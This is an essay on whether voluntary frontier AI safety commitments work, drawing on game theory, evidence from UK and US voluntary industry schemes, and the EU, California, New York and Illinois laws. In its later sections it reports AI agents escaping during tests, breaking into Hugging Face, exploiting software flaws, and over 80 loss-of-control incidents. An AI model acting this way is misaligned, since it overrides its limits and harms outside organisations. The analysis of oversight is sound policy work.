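A simple game with invented numbers shows why two companies might both rush even though both would prefer to wait. Companies A and B each have a new model and must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to delay it for safety work or release it now. The numbers represent what each company gains and exclude harm to the public.

| | B delays | B releases |
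|---|---|---|
| A delays | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. Releasing is better for A by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

A will change its decision only if something lowers its payoff from releasing by more than 1. Releasing would then be worth less to A than delaying, which still yields 3 if B delays and 0 if B releases.

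| Cost to A of releasing | A's gain if B delays | A's gain if B releases | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | Release |
| Damage to reputation, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Release |
| Fine of 10 with a 20% chance of detection, 2 on average | 2 | −1 | Delay |

Bad publicity that lowers each company's payoff by 0.5 doesn't stop either from releasing. The fine does if it applies to both, and each then gets a payoff of 3. Its effect depends on inspection as much as on its size. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the same fine would cost each company 0.5 on average, no more than the loss from bad publicity, and both would release again.

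Suppose the fine applies only to A, perhaps because B is in another country. A still delays, because releasing would leave it with −1 instead of 0 if B releases, and 2 instead of 3 if B delays. B releases and gets 4, while A gets 0. A is worse off by 1 than with no law, and by 3 than with a law that covered both. Developers fear this outcome from a rule that binds only them, and British ministers have a related worry about companies outside their jurisdiction.

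Companies release models repeatedly, which could make voluntary restraint work better. Suppose two companies each delay releases as long as the other does, but if either breaks this pattern, both release in every later round. The company that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses total 2*d*/(1 − *d*). This is more than 1 whenever *d* is above one third, so even a fairly impatient company would keep delaying.

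But each company has to be able to see whether the other really delayed, which is difficult when the dangerous work happens before release. Each also has to expect later rounds, because a company that thinks its next model could win the race permanently has little reason to fear retaliation. There are also more than two frontier developers, so a single company that refuses to take part can undo the arrangement.

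### How much will a company give up alone?

Companies do sometimes accept costs that they would avoid in this game. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

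These steps have a competitive drawback. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant part of a lead. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reputation for caution may sometimes be worth more to a company than it is in the game.

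The waiting period also gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do alone. Amodei thinks a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company's own wait is 14 days. He calls the voluntary steps experiments and does not present them as permanent, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped the promise to pause.

### Developers ask for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, partly so that companies could check that their rivals were slowing down. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, but warned that some forms of coordination were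 "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the idea within hours, as did Elon Musk, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

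In Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, he turned the idea into five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
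- A waiting period would stop a much more capable model from immediately helping to build the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei's explanation is close to the logic of the game. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public even if the rest behaved well (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

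The proposals go further than what developers offered earlier in the year. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None had offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. Amodei's proposed law would not have to wait for China, but it leaves important terms open, such as how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

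### Would such rules favour the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that Amodei should decide how to slow it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A speed limit on every company could help the leading company stay ahead.

Amodei has a commercial interest in such rules. He wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the game, a fine that covers both companies raises each one's gain from 1 to 3, so a purely selfish company would lobby for it. The public also benefits when both companies delay, but because a developer can support a law out of self-interest, its support is weak evidence that the law is strict enough.

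The game includes no newcomers, though, and they are the companies most likely to suffer. A small developer would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for testing and accommodate evaluators. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups but could slow one just as it began to catch up. The waiting period, however, would affect the leader first, because it applies to models much more capable than existing ones. Of his proposals, tighter controls on chip exports to China would most plainly help American developers against their competitors, whatever the security merits.

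The details of a bill would matter more than who supports it. Legislators could base its duties on what a model can do, and let a newcomer with good safeguards pass the tests as quickly as an established company. They could also keep incumbents from choosing or controlling the licensed testers.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and wants product liability instead of official approval to keep developers in check (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability can work like the fine in the game if a company expects to pay more than it gains by rushing. It would also leave established companies no approval process to influence. But a court can't make a company pay more than it has, so the threat is weakest for the largest disasters.

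Washington has so far left most of the decision to the companies. Basu summarised the September accord's message as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly response outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, in which case a law would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

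## What have voluntary schemes achieved in other industries?

Voluntary schemes in other industries have mostly changed little when companies chose their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them. They have done better when outsiders measured the results and companies expected a law if the results were poor. Researchers can be more confident about these schemes than about AI companies' policies because they had years of data on pollution, sugar and pay, and could sometimes compare companies inside a scheme with those outside it.

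### Sugar in food and in drinks

In 2016 the British government asked food companies to cut the sugar in ten kinds of food by 20% by 2020. These were the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake, including biscuits, breakfast cereals and chocolate. Compliance was voluntary. For soft drinks, the government chose a tax, the Soft Drinks Industry Levy. From April 2018 companies paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24p on those with 8 grams or more. They could avoid the tax by using less sugar.

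The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives results for both.

| Change, 2015–2020 | Food, voluntary target | Soft drinks, levy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | Down 3.5% | Down 46% |
| Volume sold | Up 8.1% | Up 21.3% |
| Total sugar sold | Up 7.1% | Down about a third |

The last figure for drinks follows from the two above it. People bought 21.3% more of these drinks, but each litre contained 46% less sugar on average, so the total sugar sold in them fell to about 66% of its earlier level (1.213 × 0.54 ≈ 0.66). Some of the rise in food sales came from the first months of the pandemic, when people ate more at home.

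This comparison makes the levy look somewhat better than it was. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, but sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. The sugar content of chocolate fell by only 0.9%, compared with 14.9% for breakfast cereals and 13.5% for yogurts. Even so, no category reached 20%. The figure for sweet spreads fell by 10.1%, largely because shoppers bought more peanut butter.

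Milk drinks are an exception. The levy did not cover them, and in 2018 the government asked companies to cut the sugar in them by 20% by 2021. Sugar in packaged milk drinks fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, so companies beat this voluntary target early. Milk drinks were easier to change than biscuits, and the government had said it might extend the levy to them if companies made too little progress. Cafés and restaurants had the same target for milkshakes in open cups, but the sugar in those rose by 12.7%.

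### Pledges to do what companies were already doing

A company that pledges to do what it already does can keep its pledge without changing anything. Researchers checked whether this happened in the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in England in March 2011. Businesses and other organisations chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the Health Secretary, said the deal would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

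Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, examined the plans that organisations wrote when they signed six of the food pledges. Pairs of researchers independently judged whether the deal had brought about the actions in each plan, then settled their disagreements. Of the 312 actions, the deal had probably brought about 82 (26%) and possibly another 116 (37%). Companies had already finished or started the remaining 114 (37%). Nearly half of those that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers judged that none was doing so because of the deal.

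These are judgements about documents, and some companies may have described their plans badly. But the researchers took every plan at face value, which probably made the deal look more effective than it was. Progress reports were too patchy to show how much companies had done.

The other pledges did worse. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of actions that the deal probably brought about at 15% for physical activity, 11% for alcohol and 7% for health at work. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal, and companies favoured pledges to inform customers over pledges that might reduce sales. One business interviewee guessed that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

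Researchers could apply the same method to AI, where it is equally hard to tell what companies would have done without their policies. For each practice in a frontier safety framework, they could check whether the developer had adopted it before writing the framework. This would separate new commitments from descriptions of existing work, though it would not show whether the practices were any good.

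### Chemical plants inside and outside a scheme

The American chemical industry offers the best comparison between members of a voluntary scheme and non-members. Its trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every association member had to adopt the scheme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and when King and Lenox studied the scheme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

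The study used official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. It measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, then compared how quickly members and non-members of the scheme improved.

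Companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies, and they did not improve faster after joining. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that membership did not help. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half industry-wide during the period, so comparing only members' emissions before and after 1989 could have made the scheme look successful.

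King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that let a company with a poor record look like the better members and face less pressure to improve. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to account for dirtier companies choosing to join.

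The scheme may have worked better against accidents than against routine pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that it reduced accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore learn from one another about safety when they have their own reasons to want it.

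The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have exposed members that were only pretending to comply. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, reports no discernible effect on average. A likely reason is that certifiers check whether a company has the right procedures, not whether its emissions have fallen to a set level. An auditor checking an AI developer against a framework without measurable goals would have the same difficulty.

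### What disclosure can do on its own

Published AI policies are supposed to work partly by exposing companies to public judgement. Britain has tested that idea on pay. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay, but the law does not require them to reduce it.

Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024) compared employers on either side of the size threshold before and after the duty began. They found that disclosure narrowed the gender pay gap by 19%, for example from 10% to about 8%. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements*, an earlier paper that they merged into this one, estimated that the gap narrowed by 1.6 percentage points. There was some evidence that the employers most exposed to public scrutiny changed most.

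*The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a less favourable study, which found that the published gaps narrowed between the first and second years only at employers with 250 to 499 staff. The two results are compatible, because a comparison around the threshold mostly covers employers of about that size and provides little evidence about the largest ones.

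So disclosure alone can change conduct, but employers closed the gap by slowing the growth of men's pay rather than by raising women's. This improved the published figure and saved them money. A developer that delays a model to make it safer loses money, so publicity would have to be much stronger to produce the same effect.

The law also required every large employer to report the same figures, so anyone could rank the results. AI developers write their policies in their own terms and choose their own thresholds, so a journalist who wanted to name the worst performer would first have to decide what to measure.

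### How the threat of a law works

Economists explain the success of some voluntary schemes by companies' expectation that a law will follow if they refuse to take part. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this for agreements to cut pollution. Suppose a law would cost a company £10 million and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that it will pass. The expected cost is £5 million, so the company gains from any voluntary agreement that costs less than this and prevents the law. If the company thinks the chance is 10%, it will spend no more than £1 million.

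On this account, companies take part in a voluntary scheme only while they believe legislation is possible, so the scheme isn't really an alternative to legislation. It will also usually require less of companies than the law would have. The public may still be better off if companies can achieve the same result more cheaply than they could have with the methods legislators would have prescribed.

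Two complications make the threat of legislation less reliable. The first is that a company can lobby against the law as well as comply voluntarily. In the example, it would gain up to £4 million from a campaign that cut the chance of legislation from 50% to 10%. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models this kind of lobbying and finds that voluntary agreements could still leave society better off. The second is free-riding, which *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies. If a government threatens a whole industry, a company that does nothing escapes the law as long as its competitors do enough. Some British food companies told the press they would have preferred regulation to the Responsibility Deal for this reason, much as some AI developers now ask for rules that bind their rivals.

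American nuclear power is the most encouraging example. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants. According to one detailed study, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It could report a bad operator to the government's nuclear regulator, which King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from that study, call a "gorilla in the closet". The institute did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

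Britain's salt programme did fairly well with less coercion. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency set out to cut average consumption from 9.5 grams a day to 6, and in 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, the agency tracked the salt in products and tested people's urine to measure how much they ate. Salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011. According to *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies*, average consumption had fallen to 8.1 grams a day by 2011, 40% of the way to the 6-gram target.

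The agency set the targets, whereas companies had a large say in the Responsibility Deal's pledges. It chose levels that some products in each category already met, so no company could argue that they were impossible. In 2011 ministers moved the work into the Responsibility Deal, and *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?* reports experts' claims that the work lost momentum for three years.

### When the government carries out the threat

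In October 2018 DCMS, then the government department for digital policy, published its *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*. IoT, the "internet of things", means household products that connect to the internet, such as cameras, televisions and alarms. The first three of the code's thirteen guidelines asked manufacturers to stop using default passwords, to give the public a way to report security flaws, and to say how long they would provide updates.

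Seven months later, the UK government began consulting on a law. The *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* explains that breaches were becoming common because manufacturers had left out basic protections such as unique passwords. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill* adds that officials were worried about how widely the industry had adopted the code. Parliament passed the Act in December 2022, and its duties took effect on 29 April 2024.

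The law began with the same three guidelines and left the other ten voluntary. Those three are easy to state and check, since an inspector can find out in minutes whether a camera has a default password. According to the UK government's *Impact Assessment*, officials considered compulsory labels telling shoppers whether a product met the three requirements, but preferred to require every product to meet them.

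The UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT Infographic Summary of manufacturer survey* reports that, shortly before the law took effect, 81% of surveyed manufacturers said they were preparing a declaration of compliance and 52% said they were paying for an outside assessment. These figures are self-reported and measure preparation, not better security. The voluntary code applied to everyone at once, so there are no non-members to compare with. Its clearest achievement was to give legislators a tested list of measures to choose from, but an enforceable duty came five and a half years after the code.

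### How a voluntary scheme can delay a law

A scheme can also make legislation less likely because ministers can cite it as an alternative. The best British evidence concerns alcohol. Many health experts wanted a minimum price per unit of alcohol, which the industry opposed. Hawkins and McCambridge (2019), in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, interviewed 26 civil servants, politicians, campaigners and academics about how the Responsibility Deal had affected this debate.

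Campaigners recalled officials telling them they could not discuss price within the deal. Civil servants treated the deal as their priority because ministers wanted it to succeed. Six health organisations refused to sign, and some organisations outside the deal then found it harder to see ministers. The government did promise a minimum alcohol price for England in March 2012, on the same day that companies promised to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market, but it dropped that promise in 2013. One government interviewee had seen about four rounds of voluntary initiatives on alcohol and thought politicians of both main parties found them easier than regulation.

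This is good evidence of how a voluntary scheme can displace a law, but weaker evidence that the deal stopped minimum pricing. The interviews took place years later and included nobody from the industry. Ministers also made their promise a year after the deal began, so the deal had not kept minimum pricing off the agenda entirely. Scotland passed a minimum price law in 2012, but legal challenges by the industry delayed it until 2018, which suggests that companies had other ways to resist. Labour's unfulfilled promise of an AI law raises the same suspicion that a voluntary scheme displaced legislation, but the order of events does not prove it there either.

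A government can reduce the danger by announcing at the start what companies must achieve, by when, and what law will follow if they fail. The UK government did something close to this for milk drinks, but not for the Responsibility Deal, whose members faced no consequence for missing a pledge.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Voluntary policies look more promising for frontier AI than they were for food or chemicals because there are few frontier developers, so a government can talk to all of them and each can watch the others. Nuclear power had few operators too, and an accident at one plant threatened them all. Unlike AI developers, though, nuclear operators faced limited competition because of regulation, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival.

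Most AI developers are foreign, and the threat of a British law affects them less because Britain is a small part of their market. The device law and the drinks levy apply to imports too, but Britain could more easily do without one maker's cameras than without a leading AI model. Developers also respond to threats from Washington, California and Brussels, so they may behave well in Britain because of laws that other governments have passed or might pass.

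A more serious difference is that AI has no agreed measure of risk. Nobody can yet measure how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe the way they can weigh the sugar in a biscuit. King and Lenox pointed out that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries. They could do it because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions. The British pay studies likewise relied on a law that set out who had to report. A government that wants to know whether voluntary AI policies work may therefore have to make some reporting compulsory first.

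Voluntary policies have one advantage when technology changes quickly, because a developer can rewrite its policy in a week, while the device law took years. But voluntary schemes are slow to evaluate. The sugar programme began in 2016, and the government did not publish its final assessment until December 2022. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time, so a government that waited for equally good evidence would learn mainly about models no longer in use.

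The strongest reason for doubt is that some harms are rare and severe. Polluting plants produce data every year, but an AI developer could run a serious risk for a long time without any visible result. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99^25, or about 78%. A clean record would be the most likely outcome, even though the yearly risk was far higher than most people would accept.

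The accident study offers some hope, because an AI disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it, and probably its competitors. That gives companies a reason to share what they learn about safety. But nuclear operators had a similar reason to avoid accidents, and they still had a regulator that could shut them down.

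## What changes when the law requires a safety policy?

Outside Britain, published safety policies became a precursor to legislation. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built largely around documents that companies first wrote voluntarily. These laws have widened the range of risks that companies write about and given officials ways to demand evidence. They still let each company decide most of what its policy promises, and by early December 2026 the authorities had not announced a fine under any of them.

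### From company promise to legal duty

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but gives little detail on how. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

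In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois passed SB 315 that summer and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, modelled much of it on the California and New York laws.

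Several provisions in SB 53 and the EU Code come from the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, the Seoul signatories promised to set their own thresholds, and SB 53 now requires large developers to explain how they define and assess such thresholds. The EU Code goes further by requiring that a company's risk tiers be measurable and that its models have not yet reached at least one of them. The provisions on protecting model weights in both the Code and SB 53 also come from company policies.

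The rules on outside testers changed more. California turned the Seoul promise to explain outsiders' role into a requirement, but a company can still comply by reporting that outsiders were little involved. The Code generally calls for companies to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

California's SB 53 leaves out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky. It only requires a developer to describe how it reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, so a framework that never commits the company to holding a model back can satisfy the law. The Code keeps a version of the promise, since a signatory should go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

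Legislators also added duties that companies had not offered at Seoul, such as deadlines for reporting incidents to a government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds "signs of an emerging consensus" on laws that make developers implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

### The four laws compared

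| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, usually those trained with over 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, now defined by revenue, as in California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
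| What they must disclose | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California | Framework |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes, if they signed the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | Independent auditors and the attorney general |
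| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits January 2028 |

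The details for the American states come partly from lawyers' summaries. A California Legislature analysis confirms that a company can be fined for not following its own framework. Pozza, Scott and White contrast New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day one in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes New York's new office, which will sit within the state's Department of Financial Services. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* sets out the Illinois penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered dates. The Illinois reporting deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it.

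The revenue test spares universities and start-ups the cost of the heavier duties, but a small company with a very dangerous model would also face only the lighter ones. New York originally defined a large developer by its use of computing power, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the switch to revenue narrowed the group.

In Europe, a signatory of the Code gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but may publish only a summary or nothing. This gives officials more information than they would get in California, though it may leave the public with less.

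### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls "trust but verify". Newsom commissioned the report from academic experts after vetoing the earlier bill. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning, starting from the same evidence dilemma that Sunak faced in 2023. Companies have most of the expertise, so legislators trust them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

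If three developers reported within a year that AI agents had escaped through the same kind of gap in a network, California legislators would then know of a specific control worth requiring, which no legislator could have named in 2023. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called such reporting measures "evidence-generating."

California's law relies more on trusting companies than on checking their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". Illinois tried to fill this gap with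 annual audits, but the first will not be due until 2028 at the earliest.

The Carnegie study appeared in November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed. It finds that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen it with more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think much depends on decisions officials are making now, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

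The study is a guide to carrying out the law, so it doesn't show that the law has made anyone safer. Contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well but are unlikely to be the law's harshest critics.

### Complaints about OpenAI's releases

The first public allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

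OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this autonomy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

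OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it explained that reading only when it released the model. Companies did something similar in 2025 when they decided at launch that a model was "experimental" or not "frontier". Unlike then, a court can now decide what the words mean, though none has so far. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

A second complaint, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied and pointed to the tests it had run under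 its older Preparedness Framework. But those tests do not include a separate assessment of loss of control, one of the four risks.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. That might satisfy the framework, but SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Neither complaint had led to a public case under SB 53 by early December.

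### The hack that California's law did not count

California's new AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state found that the incident fell below the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In limited circumstances, other kinds of incident count without an injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

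OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover an agent that wiped a hospital's records without reading them.

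The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped if those states' laws also did not count the event as an incident. A state that wants to learn from near misses has to define "incident" broadly enough to include an escape in which nobody was hurt.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the break-in and wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices.

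The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an investigation backed by legal powers brought out about three times as many incidents as the company had volunteered.

Even with legal powers, California did not get everything it wanted from OpenAI. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This is one side's account, but Bonta can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more, which no British official can do.

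### Europe's first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It made its first requests within about ten weeks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and used its legal powers to ask for more. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

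On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think it does not apply. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", and that requirement is hard to enforce if officials must ignore everything before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as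 a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, neither the European nor the Californian law will cover the stage at which the most serious known incidents of 2026 began.

### Did the documents change?

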